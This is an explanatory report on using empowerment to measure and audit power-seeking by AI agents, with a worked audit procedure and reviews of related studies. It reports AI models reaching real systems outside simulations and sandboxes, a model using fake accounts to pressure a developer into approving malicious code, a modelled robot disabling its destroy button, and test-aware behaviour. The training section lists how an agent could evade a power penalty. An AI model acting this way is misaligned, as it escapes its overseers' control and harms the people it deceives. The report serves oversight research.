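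Azarm and Wei (2026) measured the tendency to seek power more directly in *SysAdmin*. They put frontier language models in charge of a simulated Linux system and looked for behaviour beyond what the task required, such as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination. A language model judged the behaviour, and Azarm and Wei used human judgements to correct its bias. The corrected rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5% across models. When the prompt explicitly called for power-seeking, the method detected it every time. A system administrator has extensive access from the start, so an agent in that role could have high empowerment and never try to get more.

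### Later tests and newer models

The language models in these experiments are old by late-2026 standards. The OpenAI models date from 2024 and 2025, and none completed more than about 17% of the tasks in any WebArena domain. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of EELMA on newer models.

A rerun would test whether the link between effective empowerment and performance holds when agents become good at their tasks. The weak agents in the games scored low because their actions often had no effect. A very capable agent could also score low, because it reliably takes the best action. Effective empowerment would then fall as performance improves.

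Only Garg and colleagues seem to have tested the method since, by adapting it to recordings of simulated robots. In one set of recordings, a four-legged "ant" walks through a maze, and in another it plays with a ball. The adapted method produced reasonable but noisy maps of empowerment that captured only the broad pattern. Garg and colleagues judged the maps by eye, because nobody can calculate the true values in these environments. They also changed the method to handle continuous movements, so its performance with robots is limited evidence about its performance with text.

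Garg and colleagues mainly object that such estimators describe the current policy, which can be a very weak guide to the most control an agent could have. Their own method instead uses only recorded data to train a set of skills whose outcomes are as distinguishable as possible. Even this method can miss control that the recordings don't demonstrate. In one dataset, the ant nearly always dribbled the ball when it was nearby. When they kept the learned skills too close to the recorded behaviour, the map showed low empowerment exactly where the ball was, although the ant has the most control there. An estimate from logs would similarly miss the control of an agent that has access but always uses it in the same way.

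Song and colleagues name two further limitations. Having more options doesn't always mean having more power, since one strong job offer can help more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. EELMA also doesn't capture indirect power, such as influence over other people's beliefs and decisions. An agent that persuades a colleague to approve its requests may look no more empowered if the effects never appear in the text it reads. Measuring this influence requires looking at the people as well as the agent. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) looks at programmers working with a coding assistant, and uses empowerment to describe the programmer's control over the code.

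## Measuring the power that people lose or keep

A coding assistant and the programmer who uses it each have an empowerment. To calculate the programmer's, an analyst treats the programmer's actions as the input to a channel and the later state of the code as its output. The assistant's behaviour is part of that channel, so a change in the assistant can raise or lower the programmer's empowerment.

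In the office building, a colleague in the corridor with a keycard can reach any of eight places in one step, which gives 3 bits of empowerment. If the delivery robot starts parking across the doors of four offices, the colleague can reach only four places, which gives 2 bits. The robot's own empowerment may not have changed. An AI system can therefore reduce people's power without gaining any, and measuring only the system's power would not reveal the loss.

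### From Asimov's laws to helpers and adversaries

Salge and Polani proposed a substitute for each of Asimov's three laws. They replace the law about self-protection with the robot's own empowerment, and the law against harming people or letting them come to harm with the person's empowerment. They replace the law about obeying orders with the influence that the person's actions have on what the robot later senses.

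Salge and Polani wanted to avoid rules written in words, because a robot cannot easily relate "harm" to its own sensors and lawyers argue about what counts as harm in particular cases. Empowerment doesn't require a definition of harm. An injured person can do less than a healthy one and a dead person can do nothing, so a robot that keeps someone's empowerment high has a reason to protect them. It also has a reason not to lock them in a padded room for their own safety. Salge and Polani cite a 2013 study in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was higher.

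They did not present these measures as a complete ethics for robots, and the measures have clear gaps. Pain that leaves a person's abilities intact does not lower their measured empowerment. A person also has as much influence over a robot that does the opposite of every order as over one that complies, so measuring influence does not measure obedience.

Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues had built computer-game companions that maximised a combination of their own empowerment, the player's, and the influence of one on the other. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) added a policy that minimised empowerment, which turned the character into an adversary. In a dungeon game, the character adapted its hostile behaviour to new levels, rules and abilities without any change to the policy. The study was qualitative and exploratory, so it gives examples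 of hostile behaviour but does not measure how well the method works. It still shows that a good estimate of a person's empowerment is as useful for obstructing them as for helping them.

Later researchers trained assistants to raise a person's empowerment. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, Yuqing Du and colleagues added the person's empowerment to an assistant's ordinary reward in 2020, measuring it by the variety of final states the person could reach instead of by channel capacity. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* instead trained assistants to maximise the influence of the person's actions on future states, estimated by contrastive learning. Both methods are attractive because the assistant doesn't have to work out what the person wants. For the same reason, both can favour control that is useless to the person, like the board of switches that served none of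 the user's goals.

### Cannell's proposal to empower humanity

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) bases a proposal for making advanced AI safe on the instrumental convergence thesis. If power helps with nearly every long-term goal, an AI system can make people more powerful and let them pursue whatever they value, without needing a detailed model of human values. Cannell adds that values change over time, so an AI system built around a detailed copy of today's values could lock in mistakes.

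The argument consists of four statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), of which Cannell holds that at least one must be true:

- Instrumental convergence towards empowerment does not hold in realistic environments.
- Approximate empowerment is not a useful motive for AGI.
- AGI will not learn models of itself and of others.
- The difference between altruistic and selfish AGI comes down to whose empowerment it maximises.

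Cannell finds the first three hard to accept, which leaves the last. A commenter replied that all four could be false, and the argument does not rule that out. An AI system that maximises its own empowerment only has to identify itself, while one that empowers humanity also has to determine which people count and combine their scores. Cannell leaves open how it should do this.

Cannell's main evidence is an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, who trained an assistant to increase the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. In a grid world, the assistant opened a door for the leader. When its planning horizon was long enough, it also moved aside, which let the leader collect a reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the tunnel because the leader would have had fewer options inside. The assistant had no information about the reward in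 either case.

### When people want to spend their power

Charlie Steiner objected in a comment on Cannell's post that an AI system whose only goal is for people to be powerful has a reason to stop them from using their power, because that might use it up. The agent in the row of one-way doors hoarded its coins for the same reason. An AI system that compared a person's empowerment in this way would rate keeping a coin above spending it, even if the person was saving it to enter the next room.

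Steiner's larger worry is that the AI system would change people's values until they wanted power for its own sake, whatever they cared about at the start. The mathematics partly supports this. Empowerment contains no term for goals, so an AI system that maximises it loses nothing by changing a person's goals. If the system adds up the person's empowerment over time and can predict their behaviour, it gains by making them thriftier.

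Cannell replied that the conflict is between the short term and the long term. An AI system could use learned human values for short-term choices and empowerment for the rest, which is why the title includes "almost". Cannell also argued that a system that really empowered people would give them power over itself, and that producing wealth for people would be easier for a very capable system than changing their minds.

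These replies reduce the problem but do not remove it. Cannell's case depends on the claim that the best plan for gaining power and the best plan for satisfying a person's values become the same as the planner becomes more patient. The cheese-liking agent is a counterexample, because it ends up in the least empowered place in its maze however patient it is. People also have long-term goals that use up power permanently. Someone who gives away their savings to build a hospital wants a lasting result and remains poorer afterwards.

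Another commenter cited Du and colleagues, who tested an assistant as copilot in a simulated moon landing. When they gave the human-empowerment term too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. The commenter attributed this to a craft having fewer options near the ground. Cannell blamed the short horizon, arguing that if fuel were limited and the pilot had years to live after landing, the most empowering plan would be to land. That is plausible in this case because the pilot's survival depends on landing. But a longer horizon doesn't help a tourist who wants to spend a day in a submarine, or a protester who wants to be tied to a tree, since both want to give up options for a while.

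Another objection is that maximizing a person's empowerment may not let them choose what happens. Suppose an AI system puts a person in front of a machine that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's empowerment is enormous because each action leads to a different future, but they have no idea which action leads to which future and, unlike in the scrambled-button problem, no chance to learn.

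Even if the proposal worked, it would make power-seeking harder to interpret. Cannell expects altruistic and selfish AGI to behave alike at first, because both would gather power before using it. Observers would then struggle to distinguish them by their words or actions, so Cannell suggests testing them in simulated worlds and examining their internal workings.

### How helping one person can disempower another

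Most of these experiments involve one assistant and one person to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander, someone who shares the space but whom the assistant isn't told to help. For example, a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their own work.

They measure the bystander's loss by comparing two assistants in the same environment:

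D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

Here J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with less weight on later steps. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is positive. The definition doesn't refer to intentions or require the assistant to gain power.

Yang and colleagues chose effective empowerment over simpler measures of side effects, which are based on whether a state is still reachable. Suppose a robot insists on carrying a coworker to whichever room the robot picks. Every room may still be reachable, but the coworker no longer decides where to go. A reachability measure could stay the same, whereas empowerment would fall.

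Their main theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with what the reference assistant would have achieved. If the trained assistant chooses these actions often enough that the bystander's losses outweigh any gains from the assistant's other behaviour, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. For example, if five extra trade-off actions each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.2 bits, the bystander loses 1 bit from them. If everything else the assistant does raises the bystander's empowerment by at most 0.6 bits, the net loss is at least 0.4 bits.

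The theorem does little more than add up losses, and its inequality doesn't include the size of the user's gain. The proof can also count the same loss several times, because it sums the losses from successive steps and the loss from each action already includes its later effects. The conclusion therefore holds only if the allowance for other effects is large enough to cover the double counting. The theorem is more useful for describing what to look for than for predicting how often it happens.

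### What the grid-world experiments found

To find out how often it happens, Yang and colleagues generated random layouts of walls and movable boxes on a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square and get a new goal when they arrive. The assistant can clear or block their way by moving boxes. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment three steps ahead and others to infer the user's current goal and help with it. Neither kind of training took the bystander into account. For comparison, another assistant acted at random.

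Each of the four sets of abilities was tested on 100 layouts. The table gives the share in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

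The full range is therefore 27% to 96%. An earlier version of the paper gave 27% to 56%, which matches the column for empowerment maximisers alone.

The assistant's objective made a large difference when the assistant could move any box or freeze people, but no significant difference when it could move only adjacent boxes. Both kinds of assistant worked in the same layouts, so the layout alone can't explain the gap. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way, and that freezing the bystander removed the noise. The empowerment maximiser calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it already allowed for interference and may have had less to gain from freezing the bystander. Training the empowerment maximiser with a realistic model of the bystander, and seeing whether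 it starts freezing them, would test this hypothesis directly.

More capable assistants sometimes disempowered bystanders less often. Among empowerment maximisers, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box remotely. Yang and colleagues think that an assistant with more ways to help is less likely to do harm by accident. But the remote assistant also has no body on the grid, and in the examples they examined, assistants with bodies did harm partly by standing in the way. One stayed on the bystander's goal square, and another stood in a narrow gap it had built from boxes. The lower rate could therefore reflect the removal of an obstacle as well as greater capability. The further fall to 27% when the assistant could also freeze people is too small to distinguish from chance.

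The percentages should be interpreted as comparisons with a random assistant. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the trained assistant didn't move it. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant that can move any box would sometimes free the bystander by accident. It would not count if the reference assistant did nothing. In the last condition, the random assistant can also freeze the bystander, which lowers the baseline.

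Yang and colleagues also calculated empowerment differently from how they defined it. Their definition of effective empowerment uses the policies that everyone actually follows. In their algorithm, the person tries each first move equally often, and all other moves, including the assistant's, are random. The score is the amount of information that the first move gives about where the person is after three steps. The trained assistant affects this score only through the situations it creates, such as a blocked passage. This change avoids the familiar problem that, under the definition, a bystander who always walks straight to a known goal would have almost no effective empowerment.

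The layouts also aren't a sample of real shared spaces. The generator puts boxes around the user and keeps the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path, so the user needs help from the start and the bystander mostly doesn't. In a separate set of 110 layouts with keys, an empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary assistance can disempower others and that the assistant's objective matters, but not of how common this is outside the grid.

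Yang and colleagues used the layouts with keys to test a remedy, an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander collected more reward, but the user collected less. Yang and colleagues chose to weight both people equally, and know of no objective way to decide whose power should count for more.

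### Counting attainable goals and sharing power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes combining people's power by a method other than simple addition. Heitzig and Potham start from individual power, the sum of how reliably a person could attain each of a set of candidate goals. They object to using channel capacity instead, arguing that it has no clear connection to attaining goals, doesn't account for the limits of human reasoning, and doesn't cover more than one person.

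The AI system in their theory doesn't try to discover what anyone actually wants. It needs a model of how people would behave if they had each goal, and a model of how the world responds. For a group of people with individual powers W, their combined power is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects those with the least. Suppose ξ is 1. Two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of 1 bit. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, their combined power is about −0.09 bits, although the plain sum is 4 bits in both cases.

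The formula makes some losses impossible to offset. If everyone starts with 1 bit and ξ is 1, no gain for one other person can make up for taking someone's only bit. If ξ is 3, even unlimited gains for seven other people can't make up for it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. They aggregate over time and uncertain outcomes in a similar way, so periods of low power and risks of losing power also count heavily. The AI system then favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because any such measure will miss some aspects of power.

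Counting attainable goals, instead of measuring channel capacity, changes how many options an assistant should offer. Suppose a person wants exactly one of the options, and picks it with a probability proportional to e^β and each of the others with a probability proportional to 1. The number of options that maximizes the person's individual power is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where ζ is the exponent that gives more weight to reliability. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, which give the person 2.4 bits. With 100 options, the person makes so many mistakes that their individual power falls to 1.5 bits. Channel capacity would rise to 6.6 bits, because it is calculated as if the person could use all of the options perfectly.

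A person's mistakes also give the assistant a reason to ask for confirmation. In one example, a person presses the wrong button 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the assistant obeys at once, the person's ability to attain their goal is 0.89. Asking once raises it to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it because the added delay outweighs the reduction in errors.

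This partly answers the objection about spending. When Heitzig and Potham calculate whether a person can attain a goal, they assume that the AI system follows its actual policy. If the system always blocked an irreversible choice, goals that depend on that choice would be unattainable, and the person's power would be lower from the start. They conclude that the system would eventually obey. It could still have a reason to delay, because the person keeps more options until the choice is final. They also suggest giving more weight to goals that the person probably has, which would move the system towards ordinary assistance.

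An AI system with this objective might still protect itself. Heitzig and Potham model a robot that can enable or disable a pause button and a button that destroys it. In a simulation where people had 100 units of power with the robot's help and 90 without, the robot disabled the destroy button if it estimated any chance that people would press it. It left the pause button working only if it estimated the chance of people pressing it at less than about one in eleven. The robot protects itself because people would lose its help, unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being unplugged so that it can keep playing chess.

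Heitzig and Potham describe other possible side effects. A robot that does research could make discoveries that only it understands, and so gain more power than the people it serves. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would leave them less able to attain their goals. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, raises similar concerns, but notes that it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase people's combined power. That defence holds only if the measure of power is right, which is in dispute. Heitzig and Potham call for independent testing by people who try to make the approach fail. So far, the evidence consists of proofs and small models, without experiments on real users.

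### Monitoring how often people get what they want

Individual power depends on what a person could attain if they pursued goals they may not have, and no log of behaviour records that. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore offer a second formula for systems already in use. It requires a log divided into runs that shows, for each run, which of N candidate goals the person was pursuing and which of the N goals were met, including any the person wasn't pursuing.

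Let P be the share of runs that met the goal the person was pursuing, and K the average number of candidate goals that a run met. A goal picked at random from the list would then be met with probability Q = K/N. Goal revelation, which is how much the course of events reveals about the person's goal, is at least

P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − Q)]

This quantity is zero when people get what they want exactly as often as chance would give it to them, and it grows as the two rates move apart in either direction. The reasoning is that if runs meet the pursued goal much more often than other goals, what happens must depend on what people are trying to do. With four candidate goals, goal revelation can be at most 2 bits, and the formula gives these minimum values:

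| Runs that met the pursued goal | Goals met per run | Minimum goal revelation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1.37 bits |
| 90% | 2 | 0.53 bits |
| 60% | 1 | 0.40 bits |
| 25% | 1 | 0 bits |
| 0% | 1 | 0.42 bits |

The second row is low because a random goal would succeed half the time, so a success rate of 90% is weaker evidence of the person's influence. In the last row, the system always delivers one of the goals that the person did not want. The formula gives it a higher value than a system that succeeds 60% of the time, because the outcome still provides information about what the person wanted. Anyone who uses the formula therefore needs to check that P is above Q before treating a high value as good news.

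Unlike Heitzig and Potham's measure, the formula needs no model of how people would pursue goals they don't have, and it allows one run to meet several goals. It also works with a moderate amount of data. If 400 runs give a success rate of 90%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. Lowering the success rate by two standard errors, to 87%, reduces the guaranteed minimum from 1.37 to 1.24 bits if the average number of goals met is exactly 1.

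The result still depends on correct labels, on how the analyst divides the log into runs, and on the list of goals. The formula also assumes that people pursue each goal on the list equally often, which can mislead if they stop asking for what the system does badly. Suppose an office assistant always fails to book travel, and staff stop asking it to. Its recorded success rate rises, although the staff can do no more than before. An analyst could catch this by tracking how often people pursue each goal as well as how often they succeed.

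Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against using the formula to train a system, because rewarding a system for its own measurement corrupts the measurement. An assistant trained this way might steer people towards requests it can easily meet. The formula also covers only people whose goals appear in the log. If the delivery robot blocks a corridor while serving someone else, the colleague who has to turn back appears in none of its runs. Detecting that loss requires a comparison with a reference policy like the one Yang and colleagues used.

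## What an audit for power-seeking could learn from empowerment

An auditor can also use a reference policy to judge whether an AI system has gained more power for itself than its work required. Suppose an agent on a company's server finishes every task correctly but collects passwords along the way. Someone who checks only the finished work would miss this. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* similarly criticizes tests built around a few goals, because they can miss an agent that is pursuing something else. Empowerment could measure how much control the agent gained, but the auditor first has to decide which kinds of control count and how much the task required.

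### How an audit could work

The following procedure combines ideas that researchers developed for other purposes.

1. List the outcomes that count. On a server, these might include the contents of important files, whether backups and logging are running, and who has an account. Leave out scratch files and error messages, which add bits without adding power.
2. Choose a horizon and a set of commands. Include the commands that the agent's present access allows, but not those that would obtain new access.
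3. Choose a reference policy, such as the way a competent administrator would do the same task with as little access as possible.
4. Calculate empowerment before and after each action, for both the agent and the reference policy.
5. Subtract the highest value on the reference route from the highest value on the agent's route. The result is the excess.
6. Repeat the task many times, varying how useful the extra access is, and record how often the agent takes it.

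In symbols, with sₜ for the states on the agent's route and rₜ for those on the reference route,

excess = max over t of Eₙ(sₜ) − max over t of Eₙ(rₜ)

The restriction in step 2 deals with the problem that arose with the delivery robot's keycard. At a longer horizon, taking the keycard added nothing to the robot's empowerment, because the robot could still have taken it later. Without the restriction, an agent that could seize administrator rights at any moment would likewise show no gain when it seized them.

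Step 4 uses empowerment rather than effective empowerment because an agent that always seizes the same rights would have an effective empowerment of zero. This choice makes the audit harder, because a log records only the commands that the agent used, whereas empowerment also depends on the commands it could have used. The auditor would have to test those on a copy of the server. With 50 commands and a horizon of six steps, there are more than 15 billion sequences, so the auditor could test only a sample and might miss a rare sequence that gives the agent control of everything.

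### Two ways to repair a file

Suppose an agent has to repair a damaged settings file. Its ordinary account can edit three files, and the auditor counts two possible versions of each, so the agent can bring about 2³ = 8 outcomes and has 3 bits of empowerment. It could repair the file with this account, or it could first take administrator rights, which would also let it switch backups, logging and a colleague's account on or off. These three more on/off choices would give it 2⁶ = 64 possible outcomes, or 6 bits. Both routes repair the file, but if the reference policy uses the ordinary account, the second route has an excess of 3 bits.

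These figures assume a horizon long enough to change every setting. If each command changes one setting and the agent can also do nothing, shorter horizons give a smaller excess:

| Horizon | Ordinary account | Administrator rights | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.00 bits | 2.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 2 steps | 2.81 bits | 4.46 bits | 1.65 bits |
| 3 steps | 3.00 bits | 5.39 bits | 2.39 bits |
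| 6 steps | 3.00 bits | 6.00 bits | 3.00 bits |

If the agent gave up its administrator rights after the repair, an auditor who compared only the final states would find no excess. That is why step 5 uses the highest value on each route. But the highest value is the same whether the agent held the rights for a minute or kept them, so the auditor should record the final value as well.

The number of bits also doesn't identify what the agent gained. Access to three more unimportant files would add 3 bits too, but wouldn't let the agent switch off the logs. An auditor would learn more from a list of the newly reachable outcomes than from the number of bits.

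A simple list of the agent's permissions would often show the same thing with much less work, but it can understate the agent's control. Suppose the ordinary account can write to a folder, and a backup program runs every script in that folder each night with administrator rights. The list would show access to one folder, but by the next morning the agent could have changed any of the six settings. A calculation that follows the effects of each command would reveal this if its horizon included the night. The auditor would still have to decide whether writing such a script uses access the agent already has or obtains more.

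### False alarms

Excess empowerment is not always a sign of power-seeking. If only an administrator can repair the file, an agent that takes administrator rights is doing what the task requires. The excess is 3 bits if the reference policy gives up and 0 if it also takes the rights, so the result depends on how well the auditor understands the task.

Someone else may also have given the agent its new access. If the IT department upgrades the agent's account during the repair, empowerment rises by 3 bits between one command and the next, whatever the agent does. To check for this, the auditor could restore a copy of the server to its earlier state and see whether empowerment still rises when the agent does nothing.

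Even with a perfect model of the server, a third kind of false alarm remains because authorised and unauthorised access get the same score, as they would in the login experiment with GPT-4o. The auditor could add a rule that sets the excess to zero when the system's owner has approved the access, but that rule would then decide the result in the cases where people disagree about what the owner approved.

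### Control that the calculation misses

The opposite error occurs when the agent gains control over something the auditor did not list. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three tests in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth. In all four, the model's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An auditor who based the list of outcomes on the intended design would have left out every real system the models entered.

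OpenAI had disclosed a related incident shortly before. Several of its models left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. A calculation based on the known ways out of the environment would not have included this one, and an estimator trained on logs could have accounted for it only after an agent had used it.

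Anthropic found its incidents by searching transcripts for signs of contact with the outside world. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set from runs that had internet access. After finding the fourth incident in that set, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs such as public internet addresses flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. It required only an idea of what contact with the internet looks like in a transcript, not a list of every system a model might enter. An auditor could use a similar search to find suspicious runs, then use empowerment to assess how much control the agent gained in each.

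Influence over people is harder to measure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

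The auditor would have registered this as a gain in control only if the list had included the developer's decision and the state of the developer's project, neither of which was part of the simulated network. The auditor would also have needed a model of how the developer responds to pressure. Suppose the developer would approve the code 10% of the time without pressure and 40% of the time with it. Choosing whether to apply pressure then gives the agent only 0.09 bits of empowerment over the decision, less than a tenth of what it gets from being able to edit one file on the server.

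The result changes if the auditor also counts what the malicious code could do. Suppose the agent can write the code to do any one of about a million (2²⁰) different things once the developer approves it, and every rejection looks the same. A 10% chance of approval then gives the agent 2 bits of empowerment, and a 40% chance gives it 8, so the pressure adds 6 bits. The audit could therefore rate the fake accounts as trivial or as more serious than taking administrator rights, depending on how far the auditor follows the consequences.

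### Counting what agents do

Behavioural tests avoid some of these problems because they assess the agent's actions directly. Azarm and Wei's *SysAdmin*, for example, measures how often language models go beyond what a task requires. O'Rahilly and Kaviani's *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (2026) describes Anthropic's Siren test, which is for agents that work in a sandbox, a closed-off workspace with restricted access to files, tools and networks. Each scenario gives the agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something outside the sandbox that would help with the task.

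*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Siren has 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The item outside the sandbox may be a file, a credential or a service that resembles the internet. The instructions never allow the model to leave, but they may include a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards of its released products.

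The scoring separates reaching outside the sandbox from misusing what is there, which means using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6%. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8% and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. In a separate evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used outside material 39% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

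An empowerment audit would not make Siren's distinction, because a model that finds a way out and reports it may have as much empowerment at that moment as one that finds the same way out and takes a password. The audit would therefore put many of the 21% to 32% in the same category as the much smaller group that misused what they found.

The models' behaviour also varied with the instructions, even though the sandbox had the same weaknesses. Faisal reports that removing deadlines and warnings changed how often the models reached outside the sandbox by at most 6 percentage points. Some instructions gave the model wide powers on the computer it was using, or asked for a thorough search and an account of where it had looked. Removing these lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Naming the type of sandbox and adding six explicit rules about its boundary made each model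 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside.

These results suggest that the models often reached outside because of how they interpreted their instructions. An agent determined to gain control would have less reason to stop when someone explained the rules, unless it expected the rules to make punishment more likely. But the results don't rule out a tendency to seek power as a means to an end. In a report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes incidents, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, that were "aimed at completing the user's task rather than pursuing any independent goal". Omohundro's chess robot would also seek control only to complete its task, so the absence of an independent goal is not evidence against instrumental convergence.

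The rate of incidents doesn't show how much control was at stake, and empowerment could help to measure that. Suppose one agent takes 3 bits of excess control in each of 20 runs out of 1,000, and another takes 20 bits in a single run out of 1,000. The first agent has a rate 20 times higher and a higher average excess, at 0.06 bits per run compared with 0.02. But the second agent's one incident may be by far the most serious. An auditor should therefore report the rate, the size of the largest gains, and what the agent gained.

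Detecting rare behaviour also requires many runs. If an agent takes unnecessary access in 1% of runs, there is an 82% chance that it never does so in 20 runs. An auditor needs about 300 runs without an incident to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and then only for situations like those in the test.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may also behave better in a test because it suspects it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses Anthropic's attempt to detect this in Mythos 5.2 from signals inside the model. A judge scored each transcript of an automated audit from 1 to 10, where 6 or higher means the signals link the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

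cheema objects that these figures don't show how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. A model that suspects a test might refuse administrator rights that it would otherwise take. It might also take them more readily because it believes that nothing in the test is real. The rate alone can't tell an auditor whether a test overstates or understates the risk.

The same question applies to the improvement since Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Anthropic has not fully established why misuse rates in Siren are lower, but its researchers think that training on examples and practice tasks with explicit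 boundaries may have helped.

An agent's awareness of a test affects only the parts of an empowerment audit that depend on its behavior. In the server example, administrator rights are worth 6 bits whether or not the agent suspects a test, because the auditor calculates that figure by trying out commands on a copy. But how often the agent takes those rights depends on what it suspects, and so does the estimate of its effective empowerment, which comes from the agent's own choices.

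An auditor can use a test to learn how much damage an agent's access would allow, even if the agent behaves perfectly throughout. This can help in deciding what access to grant. To learn whether the agent tends to seek more access, the auditor would also need evidence from ordinary use, or from tests that the agent can't distinguish from ordinary use.

### Penalising power during training

A developer might want to go beyond auditing and train an agent not to gain unnecessary power. Attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner developed with colleagues and describes in the dissertation, penalises changes in how well the agent could achieve a set of auxiliary goals. The auxiliary goals needn't resemble the agent's real task. In a simple form, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

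penalty(s, a) = (λ/k) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where the sum runs over k auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most value the agent could expect for goal i after taking action a, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the file-repair example, suppose there are six auxiliary goals, one for each setting. Each has a value of 1 if the agent could control that setting and 0 if not. If the administrator rights are available only now, taking them changes three of the six values from 0 to 1, so the penalty is λ/2. Repairing the file with the ordinary account changes none of the values, so it has no penalty. If the repair is worth 1 point, the agent prefers the ordinary account for any positive λ.

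The penalty also applies when the agent needs the rights. If only an administrator can repair the file, taking the rights gives the agent 1 − λ/2 points in total, so it repairs the file if λ is less than 2 and leaves it broken if λ is greater. The formula doesn't distinguish necessary from unnecessary access, so the developer has to find a value of λ that discourages unnecessary access but still lets the agent take the rights it needs.

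Comparing each action with doing nothing has the benefit of penalizing an agent for blocking its off switch. If the agent is about to be switched off, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve any of the auxiliary goals, while blocking the switch would leave it able to achieve some of them. But the comparison also has the keycard problem. If the agent could still take the administrator rights one step later, and discounts each step by 1%, taking them now changes three of the values by only about 0.01. The penalty falls from λ/2 to about λ/200.

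A developer could instead penalise the agent's empowerment, which doesn't require auxiliary goals. But training favours any behaviour that lowers the penalty, including behaviour that lowers the measured value and leaves the agent's control intact. In the file-repair example, this could happen in several ways:

- Hiding the results: an estimator like EELMA uses only the text that the agent reads. If the agent sends the results of its administrator commands to a file it never opens, the text reveals only the 8 outcomes of the ordinary account. Measured empowerment falls from 6 bits to 3, although the agent can still change all six settings.
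- Acting through someone else: the agent could persuade a colleague with administrator rights to run the commands. If the developer's model treats the colleague's actions as independent of the agent's, the measured value stays at 3 bits.
- Gaining control gradually: each new setting adds exactly 1 bit. If the penalty applies only to gains of more than 1 bit at a time, the agent can take control of all three additional settings without a penalty.

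The agent doesn't have to understand the penalty or intend to evade it, because training would reinforce such behaviour even if it first happened by chance. Measuring the server directly would stop the first kind of evasion, and comparing whole routes would stop the third. Stopping the second would require a good model of how the agent influences people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that people can lose control to AI systems "through many individually unremarkable transfers", which suggests that an auditor should also add up gains across tasks. Keeping the audit separate from training would remove the direct incentive to evade it, though some of that incentive would return if developers kept choosing the version with the best audit results.

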